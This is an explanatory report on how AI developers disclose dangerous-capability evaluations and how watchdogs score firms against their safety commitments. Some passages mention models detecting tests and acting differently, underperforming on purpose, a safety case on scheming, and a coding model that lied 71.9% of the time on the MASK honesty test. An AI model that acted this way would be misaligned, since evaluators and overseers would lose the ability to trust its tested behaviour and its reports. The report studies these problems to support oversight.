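| Part of the claim | What the developer can reply if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | "You tested a different version." |
| The test questions, or a description with examples | "Your questions measured something else." |
| Elicitation | "You gave the model better tools than we did." |
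| Number of questions and uncertainty | "The difference is just noise." |
| Human baseline | "62% isn't very impressive." |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | "We think the danger starts at 75%." |
| Step from score to conclusion | "That test wasn't central to our decision." |

Evaluators should record the provider and settings as well as the model's version name, which alone may not be enough to identify what was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities. For example, one might compress the model to save money or let it read less text at once.

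Developers most often neglect the last row of the table. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish a claim that a model got a certain score from a claim that it is safe enough to release. They argue that developers disclose least about the second kind, although governments and customers rely on it most. Their disclosure ratings are their own judgement, but the distinction is useful because someone could confirm the 62% exactly and still not know whether the model is safe.

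### A score of 62% and a threshold of 70%

The invented claim still lacks a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that the 100 questions are a random sample of all the questions of this kind that the testers could have asked. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual approximate 95% interval for its true score is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Questions | Score | 95% interval | Entirely below 70%? |
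|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 52.5% to 71.5% | No |
| 142 | 62% | 54.0% to 70.0% | Only just |
| 400 | 62% | 57.2% to 66.8% | Yes |

With 100 questions, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold, although 62% is still the best guess. With 400 questions, it has shown this, but only for that test and that elicitation.

The developer might argue that it only needs to rule out a score that is too high, and so use a one-sided 95% limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. For 100 questions, that limit is 69.98%, just under the threshold. Both methods are respectable, so the developer should choose one when it sets the threshold. If it chooses after seeing the score, it can pick the one that lets it pass.

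Running the same 100 questions ten times is not a substitute for asking 1,000 different questions. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula gives a narrow range of 59% to 65%, but if the model reliably knows 62 of the answers and reliably misses the other 38, the nine extra runs add no information about questions outside the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can conflate different kinds of performance and misstate the uncertainty. NIST tried a better method on 22 models and three benchmarks to estimate "generalized accuracy", roughly how well a model would do on the wider population of questions, not just those in the test.

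Finding 400 questions is also harder than it sounds. Testers usually adjust their prompts and tools until the model performs well, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to do this on different questions from those used for the final score. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20–30% of the questions for the final score, though it accepts that a large collection needs a smaller share for tuning. At 20%, a developer would need 2,000 questions to have 400 left. Tuning and scoring on the same questions would probably make a dangerous ability look greater than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a developer that tunes its filters on the same harmful requests it later reports on will get a refusal rate that is too high, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are.

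The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so adding questions can't make up for weak elicitation. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of success each time it retries one of the 38 questions it missed. Nine more attempts at each would raise its score to about 85%, well above the threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

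Whether a model's single-attempt score or its score for any success in ten attempts is more relevant depends on who would use the model. An attacker can tell which of ten hacking programs works by running them. A novice with ten virology protocols usually can't tell which one is correct, so the single-attempt score may be closer to the real danger. If a report gives both scores, readers can decide which one applies.

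### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned requirements like these into a checklist of 28 criteria, covering benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that could help someone make a weapon. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for including the minimum information and a full point for also including all or most of the further detail. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

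| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Further detail (full point) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| 1. Ability and threat | What the test measures, and which attackers and attacks it bears on | Why it is a suitable measure, and its main limits |
| 2. Meaning of the scores | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | Exact score ranges, with reasons, and whether they predate the test |
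| 3. Example | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the example is typical |
| **Test construction and grading** | | |
| 4. Number of questions | How many the model faced | If only a subset, the full number and the method of selection |
| 5. Format | Multiple choice, short answer or another type | Unusual scoring rules and departures from the designer's method |
| 6. Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
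| 7. Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| 8. Human grading | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| 9. Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic |
| 10. Automated grader | Which model did the grading | Any modifications to it |
| 11. Automated grading | Instructions and method | A sample prompt, and how the testers combined repeated grades |
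| 12. Check on the automated grader | Whether testers compared it with humans or another grader | Level of agreement, or the reason for not checking |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| 13. Model version | Versions tested, their safeguards, and whether any matches the released model | If none does, the likely difference in ability |
| 14. Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
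| 15. Methods | Prompts, tools and sampling | Detailed settings, resource limits and, if possible, sample prompts |
| **Model performance** | | |
| 16. Score | A suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum | Clearly labelled figures and the reason for choosing them |
| 17. Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs behind the figures |
| 18. Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Clearly labelled figures, or the reason for not testing |
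| **Baseline** | | |
| 19. Human participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| 20. Human scores | A suitable summary | Uncertainty, and differences from the model's test |
| 21. Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time actually spent |
| 22. If no humans took part | The reason | Details supporting it |
| 23. Substitute for a human baseline | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |
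| **Interpretation** | | |
| 24. Conclusion | Level of ability and risk, and its effect on decisions | How much each test contributed |
| 25. Contrary evidence | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them beforehand |
| 26. Forecast | Likely improvement over the next few months | Reasons, and when a model might reach a threshold |
| 27. Time for review | Some indication of the time between results and release | A rough figure |
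| 28. Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were, and how the developer handled them |

The information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because few readers will look up a dozen papers to interpret one system card.

Most of the criteria take only a sentence or two to meet. Criterion 25 is harder because a developer has to decide what would prove it wrong, ideally before it knows the results. The invented 70% threshold would meet part of this criterion, but a vague promise to consider "the totality of the evidence" would not.

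McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise this first version and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and other dangers. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew on it in 2026 to propose a broader rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would have to list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope, its uncertainties and the material needed to check it. A conference can impose this rule on papers but not on system cards.

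### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria. The best test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

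Taken together, the reports did better. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. A developer could therefore improve a lot by copying its competitors' reporting practices. But no report met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

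Some of these gaps affect how a reader would judge the model. The Gemini report compared the new model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

OpenAI's o3 report lists the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test made by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. In SecureBio's recommended format, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers of the report would have seen no progress, possibly because the easier format no longer separated the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out, so OpenAI can't fairly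 be blamed for ignoring it, but OpenAI could have told readers what its choice of format might hide.

Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, although only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. The team then settled disagreements in meetings and sent its assessments to the companies for comment. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were unlikely to conclude that it asked for the wrong things. They also chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports, so the results probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was.

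A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that basic gaps persisted into 2026. The researchers collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, they couldn't find all the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside group both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

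These figures come from a database that gathers results from leaderboards and other sources, so some settings may have been lost when the results were collected. A reader can also learn quite a lot from a report that omits the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, but much less from one that omits what score would be alarming.

### Audit cards

STREAM is mainly about the test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, were more interested in the testers. An audit card is a structured account of an evaluation that a developer can publish separately or inside a system card. It covers six subjects:

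- who did the evaluation, and their expertise;
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected.

For all of these, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

Details about the evaluators' time, access and ties to the developer can change the meaning of a result. "External experts found no serious risk" is quite strong evidence if the experts had six weeks and a version without safeguards, but weak evidence if they had three days with the public chatbot and hoped the developer would hire them again.

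Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each subject 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. No report gave a thorough account of access. All seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero on selection and payment, so they disclosed no more about this than the other reports did.

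The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that stated it had no outside review and explained why would have received full marks for that subject. Practice has also changed since then. SecureBio now follows a shared standard for evaluators and has published its own reports on unreleased models, including one on GPT-5.5.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model can fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards.

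They found that few developers reported both what a model could do without safeguards and how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do, without clearly defining the term, but not how well the safeguards worked. Google reported how well Gemini 1.5's safeguards worked, but not what the model could do without them. Meta wrote only that it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in what attackers could do with Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

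Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show what readers were missing. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
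|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge and compliance results to compare the models' risks. GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed similar compliance, but a thief who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than one who stole Gemini. The experiment doesn't show that any of the models could help build a weapon, because a model that complies may still give wrong instructions.

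Developers still publish many figures that only describe a model with its safeguards on. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests, 0.01 or 0.02 when the user attempts a jailbreak, and 0.30 for harmful tasks that the model carries out as an agent. The contrast between chat and agent tasks is useful and unflattering to xAI, but the figures don't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. The meaning of 0.00 also depends on the number of requests. With no violations in 100 independent requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

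A model can score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did so on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities. A developer that tests only the version without safeguards may therefore underestimate the risk.

### Why would a strong score still be safe?

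Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, thinks the biggest gap in these reports is the reasoning. In June 2025 he complained that developers published impressive scores on dangerous tasks and then concluded, with little explanation, that the model wasn't dangerous. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported for o3, the model matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

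He had similar complaints about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its biology tests on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion. DeepMind didn't compare Gemini's biology scores with human scores. He did accept that Gemini's low hacking scores suggested it wasn't dangerous in that respect, although DeepMind hadn't said what score would be dangerous.

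Developers can reasonably answer that written tests are easier than laboratory work. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to guide a novice through it. A model that fails the easier written test probably lacks the harder skill, but once a model passes, the developer needs different evidence, such as a trial of whether novices with the model do better in a laboratory than novices without it.

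Another partial answer is to stop claiming that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI began treating some models as High in biology that July. A developer that does this no longer has to explain away a strong score, but its case for releasing the model depends much more on whether the safeguards work.

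Another answer is to compare the model with others. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model doesn't advance its "capability frontier" beyond its more capable Opus and Mythos models. This is a good argument if those models are already available with adequate safeguards, since a weaker one then adds little danger. But it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is harmless, and it depends on the earlier judgement about those models having been right. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model only has to be comparable to another, the absolute level of danger can rise gradually without anyone noticing.

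When an evaluation report leaves out results, giving a reason that readers can check is much better than giving none. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 for biologists. OpenAI left results out of the card, explaining that the model's abilities outside biology were comparable to GPT-5.5's. A qualified user could check that by giving both models the same tests.

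Some developers argue that an overall judgement is better than a mechanical rule. Reed and colleagues accept that this may be justified while the science is young, but still want developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal substantially higher risk. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so it would mainly have to publish them. It could still depart from them if it gave a reason.

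Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a piece of evidence influenced a decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, which argued that its models were incapable of secretly working against their developers. The company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers compared the company's documents but couldn't tell whether the safety case had played a part in the release decision or was only research. If it was only research, refuting it would not undermine the company's reasons for releasing the model.

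### Test questions that are too dangerous to publish

A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone make one. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. If OpenAI published the 20 browser flaws it used to test Astra, the main problem would be spoiling the test, since those flaws were already public. Once a software company repairs a flaw, publishing a test question about it does much less harm, but there is no equivalent repair for a method of making a virus more contagious.

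STREAM lets developers black out sensitive parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Developers can also get credit for other sensitive details by giving them to an independent body and including a relevant statement from that body in the report. The statement should be specific enough that it could be wrong, such as "we read all 100 questions and found them at least as hard as the published example", because "we reviewed the evaluation" commits the reviewer to almost nothing.

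Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a developer's claim should depend on who can see the evidence. If the developer publishes the questions, code and scoring rules, it may make an ordinary scientific claim. If it shows them only to a confidential panel, it may make a strong but qualified claim. If nobody outside the developer can see them, it may mention the test but may not use it to claim that the model is below a threshold or safe to release.

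This rule could penalise an honest developer whose evidence is too dangerous to share. But governments already employ people with security clearances who study such weapons, so someone outside the company should almost always be able to examine the evidence. The rule would also remove an incentive to call embarrassing evidence dangerous.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much can remain hidden even when a developer is fairly open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. But according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety results. Anthropic's policy provides for sharing private versions of its risk reports with external reviewers, but this helps only if the reviewers can tell the public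 what they concluded.

### Complete reports that are untrue

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests in it are badly flawed. Reuel and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of completeness. Both hope that full disclosure will let readers find the flaws, but readers can do so only if the disclosures are accurate.

A developer can describe a test fully and accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any case where a model's output mentions being tested, but adds that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A researcher writing for Redwood Research argues that this awareness is one reason tests of models' alignment are less reliable than system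 cards suggest. Models might also underperform on purpose, or testers might fail to bring out the models' full ability.

Suppose a dishonest developer ran its test of harmful requests five times and published only the best result. STREAM asks for the number of runs behind the published figure, so the developer can report one. It could also include a correct confidence interval for that run, a well-chosen sample request and a full description of its grading. Its report would then look more complete than one from a competitor that published all five of its results but forgot to describe its graders.

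Registering the number of runs with an outside body beforehand would make it harder for a developer to report only the favorable ones, though the developer could still do secret trial runs first. Detail makes a selective report look more convincing, but it also makes the selection easier to catch, because it gives an outsider much of what they need to repeat the test.

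## What have outside checks of developers against their own promises found?

Few outsiders have the access or money to repeat a developer's tests, but anyone can compare what the developer promised with what it published. Some researchers score many companies against the same criteria, while watchdogs such as the Midas Project follow individual releases and report the promises they think a company has broken.

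### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split eight broad promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, companies had promised to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. This promise became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

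The researchers then searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They gave a company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. The team published its reasons for each of the 480 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If both had awarded points by coin flip, they would have agreed on about 50%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 scores. Vague promises caused many of the disagreements, since it is hard to decide what counts as "protecting children". The team credited any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct seemed to contradict it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms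 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some companies had judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

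The companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

One company's score can change such an average a lot. The 17% figure counts Palantir's score as zero, but the paper's detailed table gives Palantir all three points. With those points, the average rises to 23% and ten companies score zero.

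### What does a zero mean?

A company gets a zero if it did nothing, but also if it did everything and published no evidence. Suppose it has done a share q of what it promised and has published good evidence for a share d of that. If its documents are accurate, its score is

q × d

A score of 52% alone doesn't show how many of its promises a company kept. The company might have kept all of them and documented about half, kept about half and documented all of those, or kept 72% and documented 72% of those.

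Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept its promise about model weights and still scored zero. It might also have had a good reason to stay silent, because describing its defences in detail could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have published something without much danger.

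Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling or detecting AI-generated images and sound. The researchers automatically gave these points to companies that don't make models that generate images or sound. This added 13 percentage points to those companies' scores, as much as Apple's entire score, and is why the average for labelling was 92%, the highest for any commitment. Leaving those indicators out of these companies' totals would have been fairer.

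### Ratings of safety frameworks

A company can do well on the White House commitments and still have a weak safety framework. Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI and used a much more demanding benchmark. Its 65 weighted criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary account), with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

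The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap reflects what companies chose to write rather than what is feasible. All twelve scored zero on one criterion that matters a great deal for testing, because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

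Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of the frameworks, and they checked whether it contained a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn points for setting a danger threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. This is a potential conflict of interest, although readers can check the published reasons for its scores.

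The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, drew on SaferAI's criteria for frameworks, but its own panel of seven experts did the grading. They graded nine companies in up to six areas, using 37 indicators and no fixed weights. Anthropic came first again, but with only a C+ overall. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai got lower grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a higher one.

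| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

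The differences between columns reflect the rubrics more than the companies. OpenAI's 83% means it published evidence of at least some action on 25 of 30 points, while its 33% means its framework falls far short of what the raters would expect from a nuclear operator. The companies' order is more consistent, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places in every column.

The July grades also depend partly on agreement with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer that reports its tests perfectly could therefore still get a lower grade for rejecting that call.

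### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running of these comparisons measures disclosure, not safety. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The information ranged from training data and energy use to safety tests and customers.

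For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers invited companies to submit their own reports, scored the information, and then let companies clarify their practices and disclose more. Seven companies submitted a report, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company put into taking part.

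The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14.

Part of the fall came from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers set stricter standards for several of them. They also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. But returning companies lost points too, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, with Meta losing 29. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

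Companies disclosed many evaluations, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Concern about such overlap led OpenAI to replace a hacking benchmark when it tested Astra.

### xAI's late framework and its 50% limit

A score covers a whole company over a year or more, so it can hide a broken promise about a single model. Watchdogs look for these individual cases. Promises with deadlines are the simplest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one.

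xAI was late. It released a draft in February 2025, when the frameworks were due, but Gallagher describes this draft as largely placeholders. The fuller version arrived in August, six months after the deadline.

That version included an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. She answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do.

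Her objection is persuasive. A programmer may let an agent change files and then rely on its account of what it did. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the rule a week earlier. OpenAI had a better case in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because some wording in its framework supported its interpretation.

Gallagher could make this accusation only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

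xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily have been above 50%. But xAI's rule concerned the score, and this time the model met it.

### Seven days of Gemini Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing power on each answer. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new safety evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for this upgrade.

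A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that the upgraded Deep Think had apparently been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, so the public had access to a frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

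Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) supports part of each side's case. It reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", so Google did test the new model in the relevant mode. The model didn't reach any of the framework's danger levels, but it had crossed an early-warning threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had. The card also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which might explain the spokesperson's first answer.

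But the card doesn't give the dates of the tests, so readers can't tell whether Google finished them before 12 February. It also doesn't state which model the upgraded Deep Think used during those seven days. Google could settle the matter by publishing the two dates and the model version. If it finished the tests in time, its mistake was to publish the results a week late and describe the model confusingly. Otherwise, it released a much stronger model before it knew the results.

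The scores that raised the question exaggerate the difference between the two models, because Deep Think used extra computing power. Outsiders could still rely on the 84.6% figure because the organisation behind the test had verified it, as Google (2026) noted in its methodology. This outside check of the model's ability exposed a possible gap in Google's account of its safety, but Google's claim about additional safety evaluations had no such verification.

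### Catching edits that nobody announces

Watchdogs also need to know how a promise was worded on the day the developer made a decision. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online policies, checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. It began this collection in November 2025. An earlier Open Terms Archive collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 141 documents from 48 services between September 2023 and December 2025. The project saves each version of a document, compares it with the previous one and marks the differences.

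These collections focus on terms and usage policies. The Midas Project runs a separate tracker, Watchtower, for changes to safety policies and violations of them. Some developers also keep their own record. Google DeepMind lists four dated versions of its framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. Readers can easily compare them, but the list doesn't include the reasons for each change.

Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two companies' frameworks and found that the wording had weakened in both. xAI's draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the final framework did not. In February 2025, Google DeepMind defined one danger level partly by whether a model could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In September, it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could try to measure a doubling,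 but would struggle to show that an increase wasn't substantial.

According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI's final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. xAI may have decided that they were poor measures of danger, but someone who read only the final framework wouldn't know that xAI had dropped thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded.

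An archive can prove that a page changed between two visits, but not when the company decided internally to change it, and that date might matter under SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing amendments. An archive would also miss a change that someone reversed before the next visit.

### Has exposure changed what developers do?

The clearest evidence that outside checks can lead companies to disclose more comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. After the first edition in October 2023, the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the second. By May 2024, companies had disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, including the computing power some had used for training. Many of these disclosures directly answered the researchers' questions, so there is little doubt that the index prompted them. But most of the improvement had disappeared by the 2025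 edition, even allowing for its harder criteria.

Press criticism may have had some effect on Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing. A week earlier, a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming" and said that Google had tested the model before release. Google had published a card by 9 May, the date on the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In February 2026, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and its card together.

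However, SB 53's deadline for publishing such reports had taken effect in the meantime. Google may have become more punctual because of the criticism, the law or both.

The same problem arises with Google DeepMind's framework, which the company revised on 17 April 2026, two months after the dispute over Deep Think. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes the clearer account of when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model, which was the point in dispute. But it links this change to Google's regulatory obligations, so the Midas Project may have had little influence on it.

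Exposure has been much less effective at enforcing promises that require large sacrifices. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds, although it had the best-rated framework and must have expected criticism. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' complaint that companies were "moving the goalposts".

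Anthropic did publish a long explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account suggests that a developer held strictly to such a promise may change it to avoid breaking it, or become less willing to find the result that would trigger it.

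A developer can also stop cooperating with outside checks. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the responses of five leading companies to the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2026 five of the nine companies answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the institute's index began. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F.

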